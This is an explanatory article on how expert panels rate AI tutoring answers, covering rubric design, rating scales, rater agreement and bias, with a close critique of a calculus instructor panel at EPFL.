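# Expert rating of AI tutoring answers: scales for correctness, completeness and relevance, and agreement between raters

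## How an expert rating study works

An expert rating study measures the quality of AI answers to student questions by having experts grade them. Researchers collect questions, have an AI system answer them, and give the results to teachers or other specialists, who rate each answer on short scales such as "fully correct, mostly correct, incorrect". A student question, its context and the AI answer together make up an *item*. The experts who rate the items form a *panel*. They follow a written *rubric*, which names the qualities to look for and describes each level of each scale.

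These studies inform decisions about how to use AI in teaching. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2026) used instructors' ratings to choose and check the model that then answered questions on a calculus course forum. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) examined whether a language model could draft replies for teachers to edit and send.

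### Why people do the rating

Researchers in translation and summarising have long relied on automatic scores, usually BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and short runs of words that two texts share. A computer can use these scores to compare an AI answer with a teacher's answer almost instantly. However, they can give a good answer a low score, because student questions have many good answers that need not share words.

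*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) shows that BLEU, which scores a reply by its word overlap with the reply on record, can give a reasonable reply a score of zero. In its example, one speaker suggests seeing a movie. The reply on record turns the idea down in favour of something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both are reasonable, but the model's reply scores zero. Across real conversations, overlap scores correlated weakly with human judgement on Twitter chat and not at all on technical chat about the Ubuntu operating system. The ratings from two random halves of the human judges correlated at about 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

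Proofs have the same problem. To show that a function grows no faster than *n*, a student can find explicit constants, compute a limit, or bound the terms one at a time. Adhikari (2026) points out in *AlgoRAG* that these three proofs are logically equivalent but share almost no four-word sequences. The tutoring system in that paper scored zero on four-word overlap for all 179 of its exam-style questions. Adhikari reasonably attributes this to the metric, but wrong proofs could have scored zero too. The same answers also scored only 0.075 on a measure of similarity in meaning, which differences in wording don't easily explain. None of the six criteria in the paper's own quality score covers whether a proof reaches a true conclusion, so someone who can follow the proof still has to read it.

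Better software for comparing an AI's answer with a teacher's helps only partly. In *SEFORA*, Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026) asked people how closely pairs of comments on a student essay matched in meaning. Word-overlap scores correlated with the human judgements at below 0.1, measures that compare numerical representations of meaning at about 0.67, and the best language models at above 0.8. But even a perfect measure of matching meaning would only show that an answer resembles the teacher's, and a different answer may be just as good. *MathTutorBench* (2025) notes that tutoring has no single best teaching move at each turn.

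Software can also measure the AI answer directly, without comparing it to the teacher's answer. In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues measured length, vocabulary, readability and similarity to the student's question. Almost none of these measures correlated with the experts' judgments of whether the guidance was accurate.

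### The steps of a study

A study starts with a sample of questions, which determines what the final percentages describe. Van Mullem and colleagues randomly drew 200 of the 1,140 questions that students asked online during one semester of a Python course. They then dropped 30 that contained personal information or were unusable, for instance because they lacked context. The remaining 170 represent the semester fairly well, except for its vaguest questions, which are presumably among the hardest for an AI tutor to handle. Shin and colleagues likewise left out queries that the tutoring software had rejected because they contained too little information to answer. An instructor can also pick representative questions by hand, as in the calculus study. This makes it easier to cover every type of question, but it relies on one person's sense of what is typical.

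Next, the researchers run the AI system on every question. Van Mullem and colleagues gave each model the same instructions and the same background (the student's code, the assignment and the failing tests). The ratings apply to that combination of model, instructions and background, so changing the model or its instructions requires new answers and new ratings.

Many studies also use a *reference answer*, written by a teacher, which raters see or researchers use for comparison. It helps a rater notice what an AI answer leaves out, but it is only one teacher's answer. In the Python study, a single expert wrote all 170 references, and a language model scored other answers by how well they covered the expert's teaching points. The replies that the course's educators had sent to students averaged 2.9 out of 5. Van Mullem and colleagues attribute this low score to time pressure, but it may also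 be partly because a second teacher would have made different points. They list the use of a single expert among their limitations.

Researchers then choose the raters, and studies differ in whom they count as an expert. The calculus panel consisted of five people who teach the subject. *ToST* (2026), a study of Socratic tutoring software, recruited three university mathematics instructors and four graduate students in mathematics education or language technology. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from language-technology conferences in which people had judged longer machine-written texts. Among the papers that described their raters, half recruited specialists in the subject, 31% recruited students, and 13% used the papers' own authors. The most common number of raters was three.

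A rubric that seems clear to its writer is often unclear to others, so careful researchers test it on a small sample first. In *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (2025), two graduate students in education separately rated 20 sample answers and discussed their disagreements, which the researchers used to reword the rubric. Shin and colleagues had two experts study worked examples, rate the same 20 exchanges between students and a programming tutor, and meet to discuss the unclear cases. The disputed cases became new worked examples. Both experts then rated all 249 exchanges, with a check halfway through to keep their standards from drifting.

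The experts work alone during the main rating so that any agreement between them comes from independent judgments. Researchers may also use *blinding*, hiding the source of each answer so that opinions about AI or a particular company can't affect the ratings. *ToST* labelled its systems "System A" and "System B". *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), which compared human with AI tutors, shuffled the order of the dialogue pairs and which side of the slide each dialogue appeared on. Blinding is rarely complete, because style can reveal the source. For example, the calculus instructor's answers were brief and the model's were long.

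After the answers are rated, the researchers measure agreement on items that more than one person rated. The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of items on which raters chose the same level. Other formulas correct for matches that occur by chance. Some teams measure agreement earlier, while there is still time to fix a misunderstanding. *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* measured agreement between its two raters after 80 answers.

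Raters still disagree on some answers, and the rule for settling disagreements can change the result. Suppose two raters call an answer fully correct and a third calls it incorrect. Under a *majority vote*, the answer counts as fully correct. If the researchers score the levels 2, 1 and 0 and take the average, the answer gets 1.33, a little above "mostly correct". Under *adjudication*, the raters or another expert review the answer and decide, and they may find that the dissenter spotted an error the other two missed. This is a serious possibility when mathematical errors are subtle, and a majority vote would discard the dissenter's correct rating.

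Only about 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed describe a procedure for settling disagreements between raters. Of those, 38% used majority vote, 24% averaging and 17% a consensus process. Among education studies, *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* had raters discuss only ratings more than one level apart, which made up 1.8% of its sample. *DeepTutor* (2026) had pairs of raters choose between two tutoring systems, and counted the result as a tie when the raters disagreed. Shin and colleagues kept both experts' original marks and adjusted statistically for any difference in strictness. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) worry about studies in which raters discuss disagreements until the agreement figure looks good, because forced consensus can erase a real difference of opinion about teaching.

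The last step is the write-up, which often leaves out important details. Mei and colleagues checked each paper for 20 details that another team would need to understand or repeat the rating. The median paper gave seven, and none gave all 20. Nearly all (98%) named the qualities that the raters judged, but only about half included the raters' instructions. About half of the papers with more than one rater reported how closely the raters agreed. The survey covers language technology in general, so reporting in education research may be better or worse. A reader who sees "experts rated 80% of answers correct" will probably have to search for who the experts were and what "correct" meant.

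### Scales, pairs and whole dialogues

Raters can judge an answer by itself or choose the better of two. *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025) used both methods to evaluate a set of tutors. Annotators rating one answer at a time marked 37 responses helpful, 27 helpful to some extent and 31 not helpful. In the paired comparisons, raters chose the expert tutor's response 60% of the times it appeared.

Scales and pairwise choices support different conclusions. Raters using a scale can establish that an answer is good enough to show a student, provided they agree on what "good enough" means. Raters choosing between two answers don't need that shared standard and often find the task easier, but the answer they prefer may still be poor. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) addressed this by letting annotators mark both answers as good or both as poor. It also found that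 pairs with a clear gap in quality are easier to judge consistently than close ones. The calculus panel used scales and then asked whether the model's answer was better than, about the same as, or worse than the instructor's.

Studies also differ in what they ask raters to judge. A forum reply can be rated on its own, but tutoring usually runs over many turns, and a series of accurate replies can still make a poor lesson, for instance if the tutor solves every step before the student has tried it. Some panels therefore rate whole dialogues, either by taking part in them or by reading them afterwards. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team, used both methods. Educators played students in conversations with two AI tutors, one after the other, and experts then read the transcripts. The role-players rated Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally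 for helping them reach their learning goals, while the experts who read the same conversations preferred Gemini. One educator wrote of a ChatGPT-4o session, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was bad tutoring.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistent ratings would be with other raters or on another occasion. *Validity* is how well the ratings support the conclusions people draw from them. Agreement figures are evidence about reliability, but people often mistake them for proof of validity.

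Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose an AI answer tells a student that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … adds up to a finite number because the terms shrink to zero. Shrinking terms don't guarantee a finite sum, and this sum grows without limit. Two raters who both misremember the rule will mark every answer with this mistake as fully correct, and will do the same next month. In a classroom example from Thomas and colleagues, observers who define "engagement" as raising hands can agree closely and all miss the student who is quietly absorbed.

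Rater training raises agreement by giving raters common rules, whether or not those rules are good. Low agreement can also be hard to interpret. Thomas and colleagues describe a hint that one experienced teacher would label effective support and another would label giving away the answer. Low agreement on such a hint may come from careless rating, a vague rubric or two defensible views of teaching, and the agreement score alone doesn't show which.

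### Three kinds of claim

Studies of AI tutoring may claim that an answer is right, that it is good teaching, or that students learn from it, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

Judging whether an answer is correct requires people who know the subject well enough to catch a false statement or an invalid step. Sometimes they can test the answer. In the Python study, when a question concerned a student's own program, the expert tried the suggested fix before accepting it as a reference answer.

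Good teaching depends on the student as well as the subject. Shin and colleagues' experts judged the tutor's guidance accurate in 88% to 89% of exchanges, but found that the tutor had correctly recognised the student's mistake in only 51% to 53%. Much of the advice was therefore accurate but did not address the student's mistake. Judging this takes raters with teaching experience and a rubric that defines good teaching. Any such rubric is open to challenge because, as Google researchers acknowledged in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), research on learning has not produced an agreed set of best practices.

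Expert raters cannot tell whether students learned by reading a tutor's answers. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) comes closer by recording, separately from the quality of the tutor's feedback, whether students used the feedback in their next code edit and whether they applied it correctly. But a student can do both and remember nothing a week later. To show that students learned from the tutor, researchers have to compare their test results with those of similar students who did not use it.

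## A panel of five calculus instructors

The calculus study took place at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland. Students in its Calculus I course posted nearly 700 questions on an online forum in three weeks of exam preparation. Barghorn and colleagues built a model to help the teaching staff answer forum questions.

### The forum and the model

The course website has a discussion space beside each paragraph of the lecture notes and each exercise, so every question comes with its context. Over two semesters students asked more than 3,000 questions. The course instructor answered them or checked answers drafted by teaching assistants. The researchers removed questions about logistics and answers that only linked to the notes, which left 2,738 questions with answers. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate these from French into English. They kept 150 for the panel and used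 the others for *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task.

In one item, students have to study two infinite series by taking the limit of a quotient, *a*ₙ/*b*ₙ. A student asks whether *b*ₙ/*a*ₙ would do instead. The instructor replies in one sentence that it would, but that it changes nothing, because the goal is to see that the limit is not zero. The model's answer is also yes, followed by an explanation that the two limits are reciprocals, a discussion of limits of zero and infinity, and several repetitions of the conclusion.

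The model's answers were long partly because of how the researchers trained it. The instructor's answers averaged only 82 tokens (words or pieces of words) in English. The researchers didn't want the model to learn to be that brief, so they had a larger model write two expanded versions of each training answer, with intermediate reasoning. They checked a random 200 by hand.

An expanded answer in the paper's appendix contains a mistake that the instructor's original answer doesn't. The student asked about the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of the sequence (−1)ⁿ + 1/*n*. The expanded answer correctly gives −1, but claims that the sequence reaches this value at *n* = 1. The first term is 0, and the odd-numbered terms approach −1 without reaching it. Someone who checked only the final value would miss the error, which concerns the idea the student asked about.

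### One instructor chooses the model

The researchers considered small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because a university can run them cheaply and keep student data on its own computers. The course instructor rated each model's answers to 40 questions (10 easy, 20 medium and 10 hard) for correctness, relevance and completeness, which took about three and a half hours per model. The researchers then fine-tuned four of the models, and the instructor rated the new versions on the same questions. The best model was a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

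A single rater is a reasonable choice for ranking the models, because an instructor who is too strict will still put them in the right order if equally strict with all of them. But the order also reflects that instructor's taste, and with 40 questions a narrow win could be luck. The 40 questions may have been among the 150 that the panel later rated, since Barghorn and colleagues call both sets test questions. If so, the final score is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the winner partly for its luck on those questions.

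The panel rated answers from a small model, and the best systems of 2026 are far stronger at mathematics. Even the full-size DeepSeek R1 scored 58% on U-MATH, a test of university-level problems, while the small model scored 54% before fine-tuning and 46% after. The researchers still chose the fine-tuned version because they gave more weight to the instructor's ratings of answers to real student questions. A stronger model might make fewer mathematical errors and still misjudge how much help a student wants, so the panel's findings on style may apply to current systems better than its findings on correctness.

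### What the panel rated

Four other Calculus I instructors joined the course instructor for the second stage. The five had taught for an average of 9.6 years. The course instructor had more than 20 years of experience, so the other four averaged at most seven years.

The five instructors rated the chosen model's answers to the 150 reserved questions. All five rated the answers to 50 of these questions, the *shared subset*. Two instructors rated each answer in another group of 25, the *double-annotated subset*. The remaining 75 answers presumably had one rater each, which kept the workload down but means that half of the answers in the final results were each judged by only one instructor.

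For each item, the survey displayed the student's question, the lecture excerpt or exercise it referred to, the instructor's answer, and the model's answer with its intermediate reasoning. The instructors then filled in six scales or categories:

| What they judged | Choices |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Fully correct; mostly correct (minor issues); incorrect |
| Completeness | Complete; partially complete (minor omission); incomplete |
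| Relevance | Clear and focused; verbose but relevant; partially focused; unfocused or misleading |
| Student's intent | Explanation; hint; verification; correction; full solution; clarification; other or unclear |
| Alignment with that intent | Fully aligned; partially aligned; misaligned |
| Comparison with the instructor's answer | Better; about the same; worse |

Raters could not mark an answer fully correct if it contained a conceptual error, but they could tolerate a minor issue, such as an arithmetic slip, if it didn't affect understanding. The wording of this correctness rule leaves some doubt about whether an answer with such a slip is "fully" or "mostly" correct.

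Instructors rate an answer "verbose but relevant" if its extra material stays on topic, and "partially focused" if it includes loosely related material. These levels are adjacent on the scale, and an instructor who finds a digression useful may choose the first where a colleague chooses the second.

The second stage added the last three rows of the table, which let the panel record that an answer was true but not what the student had asked for. For example, a student who asks "Is my proof right?" may want a quick confirmation but get a full proof. The instructors had to infer each student's intent from the question because the students did not take part in the rating.

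### The ratings

The panel rated 75.3% of the answers fully correct and 12% mostly correct, which leaves 12.7% incorrect. Barghorn and colleagues report the 75.3% as the model's accuracy. Counting the mostly correct answers as correct too would give 87.3%, so two studies with identical ratings could publish accuracy figures 12 points apart.

The model did less well on the other two scales. The panel rated 64% of answers complete, 14.7% partially complete and 21.3% incomplete. Only 33.3% were clear and focused, and 43.3% were verbose but relevant. The remaining 23.3% contained loosely related material, or were unfocused or misleading.

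About half of the questions (49%) asked for an explanation, 24% asked for verification of the student's own work, and 9% asked for a hint. The panel judged 44.7% of the answers fully aligned with what the student wanted. The model did best with explanations, corrections and requests for a full solution, and worse with hints, verification and clarification.

These results also depend on the researchers' instructions to the model, which were to give mainly hints and not reveal the whole solution to an exercise. A rater could fairly call such an answer incomplete when the student had wanted a full explanation, and different instructions might have raised the score. But the instructions can't explain the poor results on hints, because the researchers had told the model to give them.

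The model's answers were as good as or better than the instructor's 36% of the time. The model did somewhat better on explanation questions, where it equalled or beat the instructor 40.5% of the time. The published percentages are consistent with it doing so on 30 of 74 explanation questions and 24 of the 76 others, or about 32%.

The percentages correspond to 113 fully correct answers and 96 that were worse than the instructor's, out of 150, so at least 59 answers were fully correct but still worse than the instructor's. Similarly, at least 46 fully correct answers were not fully aligned with what the student wanted. In interviews after the rating, the instructors said that a human teacher adjusts the answer to the student, perhaps with a quick confirmation or a well-chosen hint, while the model tended to write a long explanation every time. They also praised the model's use of the course's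 own notation and examples. Its errors were usually subtle, and the instructors worried that students working alone would miss them.

The course instructor had sorted the questions by difficulty. Easy questions needed only a sentence or two, medium ones an explanation involving several core concepts, and hard ones a deeper discussion that often went beyond the lecture excerpt or exercise. The model did best on the medium questions, which were also the most common. On easy questions, its answers tended to explain too much. On hard questions, they were often on topic but incomplete because they didn't go deep enough. The overall average therefore depends on the mix of questions, and would probably be lower for a forum with more hard ones.

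Barghorn and colleagues are less clear about how they combined several ratings of one answer. When they compared the panel with an AI judge, they took the majority vote as the human rating, and they may have done the same for the main results. They give no rule for cases without a majority, such as when two raters disagree or a panel of five splits two, two and one.

They also take the narrow confidence intervals around the correctness results as a sign that the raters were consistent. The intervals come from *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples from the data many times and recording how much the result changes. If they redrew the questions, as is usual, the intervals measure how much the percentage might change with a different set of questions, not whether two instructors would give the same answer the same rating.

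### The published agreement

The researchers published a separate table of agreement percentages for that. They don't give the number of questions behind each percentage, but every figure fits a whole number of questions if the 50 shared items were 15 easy, 20 medium and 15 hard. The counts in brackets below assume this split.

| | All (50) | Easy (15) | Medium (20) | Hard (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
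| Correctness | 92% (46) | 93% (14) | 95% (19) | 87% (13) |
| Completeness | 86% (43) | 80% (12) | 85% (17) | 93% (14) |
| Relevance | 62% (31) | 53% (8) | 65% (13) | 67% (10) |
| Alignment with intent | 90% (45) | 93% (14) | 90% (18) | 87% (13) |
| Comparison with instructor | 86% (43) | 93% (14) | 90% (18) | 73% (11) |

The counts for easy, medium and hard questions add up to the overall count in every row, so the reconstruction is very likely right. This also suggests that the researchers marked each question as either agreed or not agreed, because averaging over all pairs of raters would usually have produced fractions of a question.

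Neither the paper nor its appendices define what counted as agreement. Suppose four instructors rate an answer fully correct and the fifth rates it mostly correct. The panel agreed if only a majority had to choose the same level, but not if all five did. A figure of 92% would be impressive if all five had to match, but much less so if a majority was enough, because two of the five could then dissent on every question.

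The instructors agreed least about relevance. They said extra detail could be helpful or unnecessary, depending on the question. This may be why agreement on relevance was lowest for easy questions, where the model explained too much and raters had to decide whether that mattered. The relevance scale also had four levels, while the other scales had three, which gave raters more ways to differ.

The differences between easy, medium and hard questions are based on very few questions. With 15 questions, one question changes the percentage by almost seven points. Agreement on correctness was 93% for easy questions and 87% for hard ones, a difference of one question. The gap in the comparison with the instructor is larger, at 14 easy questions against 11 hard ones, but could still be due to chance.

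The table has no row for the student's intent itself. Two instructors might both rate an answer "fully aligned" even if one thought the student wanted an explanation and the other thought the student wanted a correction. The 90% agreement on alignment could therefore hide disagreement about what the students were asking for.

### What the raters saw and knew

The panel needed the instructor's answer for the direct comparison, and could also use it to check quickly what the course expected. But seeing it may have made the five instructors agree more than they would have on their own, because people who have just read the same answer are likely to look for the same points. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) tested *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a value one has just seen. Participants who saw an anchor before rating a chatbot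 gave ratings closer to it and were generally more consistent than participants who saw none. A teacher's answer is not a score, so the effect on the calculus panel may have been different or weaker.

The researchers could have reduced this problem by having the instructors rate correctness before seeing the reference answer and again after. The changed ratings would have shown how many errors the instructors caught only with the reference answer.

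The model's intermediate reasoning can help an expert find the exact step where an argument fails, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw a model's reasoning judged 64.5% of its answers correct, and about 42% of the answers they accepted were wrong. Reasoning and explanations led people to accept more answers overall. Calculus instructors are probably much harder to mislead about calculus, but the errors they reported finding were subtle.

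Instructors may also have read the model's reasoning less carefully when its conclusion matched the reference answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's conclusion were less likely to notice errors in its reasoning. Instructors could miss a mistake like the one in the answer about the infimum this way, because the final value was correct.

The survey also labelled the two answers, so the panel knew which one came from the model. People often judge identical feedback differently depending on its stated source, according to earlier research cited in *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026). *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes a study by Nazaretsky and colleagues in which students rated AI feedback less favourably once they learned its source. The evidence is mixed, however. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) reviews studies that found a preference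 for human feedback, but also one in which people trusted AI feedback more than a teacher's.

Removing the labels would have helped only a little, because the model's answers were so much longer. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students in a writing course correctly identified AI and human feedback every time, though other students in the study could barely distinguish a large model's feedback from a human's. The calculus researchers could have asked another teacher to write longer answers, or shortened the model's. Either change would have made the comparison a fairer test of content, but less representative of the answers students would really have received.

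Knowing the source probably affected the comparison with the instructor more than the correctness ratings. Whether a statement is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it, although a suspicious rater may search harder for errors. Judgments of "better" or "worse" leave more room for opinions about AI. They also leave room for loyalty, because four of the raters were judging the work of someone who teaches the same course.

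The fifth rater was the course instructor, who knew better than anyone what students had already learned and which notation they would recognise. But this instructor had also chosen the test questions, sorted them by difficulty, written or approved the reference answers, helped to design the survey and picked the winning model. The instructor could have rated the model lower out of pride in the reference answers, or higher out of a wish for the project to succeed.

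The course instructor was probably one of the paper's authors. Barghorn and colleagues say that the instructor designed and maintains the course website. The footer of EPFL's *Analyse 1 GM, MATH-101(c)*, a calculus course site with a question forum, names one of the co-authors as copyright holder. EPFL's *DRIL Fund* page lists the same person as the contact for a project that helped pay for the research. Four colleagues could outvote the course instructor on the shared subset, but not on questions that had only one rater. Publishing the results with and without the course instructor's ratings would have shown how much those ratings affected them.

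## Writing the scales and separating minor issues from conceptual errors

The wording of a scale can change a panel's results even when the raters and answers stay the same. One flaw often fits several scales or levels, so two careful raters can understand an answer the same way and still rate it differently.

### What each scale should capture

Correctness concerns whether an answer's statements are true and its reasoning valid. This includes asides, because a student may remember a false remark wherever it appears. Completeness concerns whether the answer contains everything the question calls for. Raters should decide what that is before they read the AI answer, or they may accept whatever it includes as complete. Relevance concerns whether the answer addresses the question without distracting material.

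The same omission can fall under correctness or completeness, depending on how the answer is worded. Suppose a student asks how to simplify √(*x*²). The answer "it is *x*" is false, because for *x* = −3 the square root is 3. The answer "it is *x* when *x* is at least 0" is true but leaves out the negative numbers. Raters can judge each sentence as written. If a sentence is false in any case it covers, the flaw belongs under correctness. If every sentence is true but the student needs more, the flaw belongs under completeness.

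Researchers also have to decide whether one flaw can lower two ratings. If raters mark "it is *x*" down for both correctness and completeness, one mistake will count twice in the results. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of AI-Generated Medical Responses*, Johnson, Goodman and colleagues (2023) had physicians rate ChatGPT's answers to medical questions. They partly avoided double counting by leaving completeness blank for answers that were completely incorrect.

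Extra detail can raise or lower an answer's rating, depending on the scale. The top level of the physicians' completeness scale was for answers that gave more information or context than expected. On the calculus panel's relevance scale, an answer with extra information cannot get the top rating.

Whether detail helps also depends on the student. One student on the calculus forum described being "a little (a lot) lost" and asked what it means to calculate, simplify or find an expression. Another only wanted to know why *k* takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A page of explanation might suit the first student and annoy the second, so raters need to know which student to imagine. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had people with mathematical training, from undergraduates to professors, work on proofs with a language model and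 rate each reply. They told anyone who could already solve the problem to judge helpfulness as an undergraduate would when seeing it for the first time.

### Separating focus from length

The calculus panel's relevance scale combines focus and length, although an answer's length doesn't determine whether it stays on the question. The name of the lowest level also includes the word "misleading", which adds a third quality that belongs under correctness, because answers usually mislead by stating or implying something false.

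It would be clearer to ask separately whether the answer keeps to the student's question (throughout, mostly or hardly at all) and whether its length suits the student (too short, about right or too long). Raters would then mark the 43.3% of answers that the panel found verbose but relevant as on topic, and those who minded the detail would also mark them as too long. Instructors could agree about the topic even if they disagreed about the length, which was the part they found hard to judge.

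Each added question takes up raters' time, so splitting a scale in two is worthwhile only if the two qualities vary separately. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026), in *EduFair-Bench*, checked this in a pilot of their scales for AI tutors. They kept "guides the student in steps" separate from "gives the student something to do next", because a tutor can ask a good guiding question and then answer it in the same turn.

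Another solution is to take length out of the score. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023), mathematicians rated answers from 1 to 5 and attached separate warnings for rambling, meaning more detail than the user wanted, and for unrelated information. An answer could have both warnings and still score 5.

### How many levels

If a correctness scale has only two levels, correct and incorrect, raters have to group an answer containing an arithmetic slip with either perfect answers or answers that state a false theorem. A third level lets raters record slips separately. Further levels can record finer differences, but each adds a boundary that raters can disagree about.

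Johnson and colleagues used six levels of accuracy: completely incorrect, more incorrect than correct, about equally correct and incorrect, more correct than incorrect, nearly all correct, and correct. Two physicians rated the same 44 answers about melanoma and immunotherapy. Their agreement was 0.3 on kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Merging the six levels into three pairs raised kappa to 0.5. Both figures are rough, with confidence intervals of 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.8. A rise is unsurprising, though, because ratings of "nearly all correct" and "correct", for example, no longer count as a disagreement. Formulas that give partial credit for near misses address the same problem without merging levels. The merged scale still required raters to separate "more correct than incorrect" from "nearly all correct", which is difficult because, as Johnson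 and colleagues acknowledge, the difference may be small.

Extra levels help little if their descriptions overlap. On the correctness scale that Collins and colleagues used, an answer with two small errors fits three levels: level 5 ("one or two minor errors"), level 4 ("one or more minor errors") and level 3 (at least one critical error or "multiple small errors").

A scale can also fail to separate the answers. In *ChatGPT-Generated Advice on Sun Protection and Skin Cancer Prevention*, all nine answers scored 5 out of 5 for accuracy, while completeness ranged from 3 to 5. The answers may have been accurate, since most of their flaws were omissions. But ranking them by accuracy would have required harder questions or finer levels near the top of the scale.

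The right number of levels depends on how people will use the ratings. Staff on a course forum can post an answer as it is, correct it first or discard it, which suggests three levels. Researchers comparing two similar models may want more. When the choice is unclear, more levels are safer, because researchers can merge levels later but can't split one without rating the answers again.

### Examples in the rubric

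Words such as "minor" and "partially" mean different things to different people, so a rubric needs examples. Frieder and colleagues illustrated most of their levels with questions about prime divisors. The prime divisors of 111 are 3 and 37. An answer of 8 and 6 is entirely wrong and scores 2, while an answer of 3 and 6 is partially correct and scores 3. The prime divisors of 222 are 2, 3 and 37, and an answer of 3 and 37 scores 4. The examples suggest that leaving out a true divisor lowers the score less than adding a false one, a rule that isn't clear from the level names.

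Researchers should check their examples. The same instructions give 2, 3, 5, 7 and 13 as a wrong answer about the prime divisors of 30,030, and 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 as the right one. But 30,030 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13, so the "wrong" answer illustrates the omission of a divisor instead of a false statement.

Lists of divisors are also much simpler than proofs. The most useful examples are probably real answers close to the border between two ratings, presented with the reasons for their ratings. Shin and colleagues took theirs from cases their two experts had found hard to settle. Zhao and colleagues held four workshops to refine their rubric. Their three annotators then agreed closely, with agreement between 0.81 and 1.00 on a measure similar to kappa.

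### When a rater cannot judge

Sometimes a rater doesn't know whether a step is valid. Before each problem, Collins and colleagues asked participants how confident they were that they could solve it alone. Some who were unsure later rated false replies as completely correct. One such reply claimed that a matrix was its own transpose (the matrix with rows and columns swapped), which was not necessarily true.

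Even trained raters can disagree widely about facts. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert checked the same 70 chatbot answers about medicines for false information. The beginner reported it in 45.7% of the answers, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%. Because the rates differ, at least two of the raters must have missed errors or marked true statements as false.

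A "cannot judge" option lets raters say when they are unsure, so researchers can pass the answer to someone else. The calculus survey had an "other or unclear" choice for the student's intent but nothing similar for correctness. However, raters may use the option to avoid hard answers. Suppose a rater marks 70 of 100 answers correct, 10 incorrect and 20 "cannot judge". The rater has marked 70% of all the answers correct, but 87.5% of those judged. Researchers should therefore publish the number of answers that nobody could judge.

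Rating scales need a separate "not applicable" option. If a tutor replies "Which part is unclear?", there is no mathematics to check. Collins and colleagues gave such replies 0 for correctness, below the 1 for "completely incorrect or nonsensical", so averaging the scores treats a harmless question as worse than a nonsensical answer. Zhao and colleagues handled this better by marking "recognises the mistake" as not applicable when the student had made no mistake, and leaving that turn out of the percentage.

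### What the calculus rule leaves open

Under the calculus panel's correctness rule, an answer with an arithmetic slip could be rated either fully or mostly correct, because the rule allows raters to tolerate slips but the middle level has "minor issues" in its name.

The rule is also unclear about conceptual errors. It excludes them from the top level but doesn't assign them to either lower level. The words "minor issues" suggest that a conceptual error makes an answer incorrect. But an instructor might hesitate to give the lowest rating to a long and otherwise accurate explanation with one false remark.

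Barghorn and colleagues gave more precise definitions to an AI judge that rated the same answers. A fully correct answer has no conceptual or computational errors, small arithmetic errors make it mostly correct, and misconceptions make it incorrect. The instructors may have read their own rule in the same way. If they didn't, they and the AI judge used different scales, which explains some of their disagreement. The AI judge's instructions also count "irrelevant phrasing" as a minor mistake and some omissions as major ones, which mixes relevance and completeness into correctness.

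### Four tests for an error

It's hard to say in general what makes an error conceptual, but raters can ask more concrete questions about it.

To tell a minor issue from a conceptual error, the rater corrects the mistake and checks whether the rest of the argument still works. If a calculation includes 7 × 8 = 54, replacing 54 with 56 will change some numbers but not the method. A proof that divides by a quantity that could be zero, however, needs another step in its argument.

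The most important question in tutoring is whether the student would learn something false. A student who learns a false rule will use it again, whereas copying one multiplication error makes only one answer wrong. To check for a false rule, the rater can write down the rule a student would take from the answer and try it on another problem.

A slip in the first line can make every later number wrong, while the same slip in the last line affects only the result. How far an error carries shows how much damage it does, but not whether it is conceptual, since the student may still learn the method from a calculation full of wrong numbers. The rubric should also specify whether raters count the consequences of an early error again each time they appear.

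Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, found large disagreements where later steps depended on earlier ones. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a language model used the same rubric to grade 30 students' solutions to a five-part proof problem in a computer science course. For solution quality, the two assistants agreed 87% of the time, while the model agreed with the graduate assistant 67% of the time and with the undergraduate assistant 63%. On the final part, the assistants agreed on 28 of the 30 solutions, while the model agreed with each of them on only 10.

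When the two assistants disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. The model often found the mistakes but graded them more harshly. Mahinpei and colleagues think this is probably because deciding whether an error is major or minor is partly subjective. The model also penalised students for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different method from the instructor's. People who rate AI answers face the same decisions as these graders of students' proofs, and they should write down each error before judging how serious it is. If two raters list the same error but choose different levels, the rubric needs a clearer rule, whereas different lists probably mean that one rater missed something.

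In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) looked for errors in GPT-4's feedback on a mock statistics exam at LMU Munich. They found at least one error in 167 of 2,389 pieces of feedback (6.99%), an average of more than two flawed pieces for each of the 70 students.

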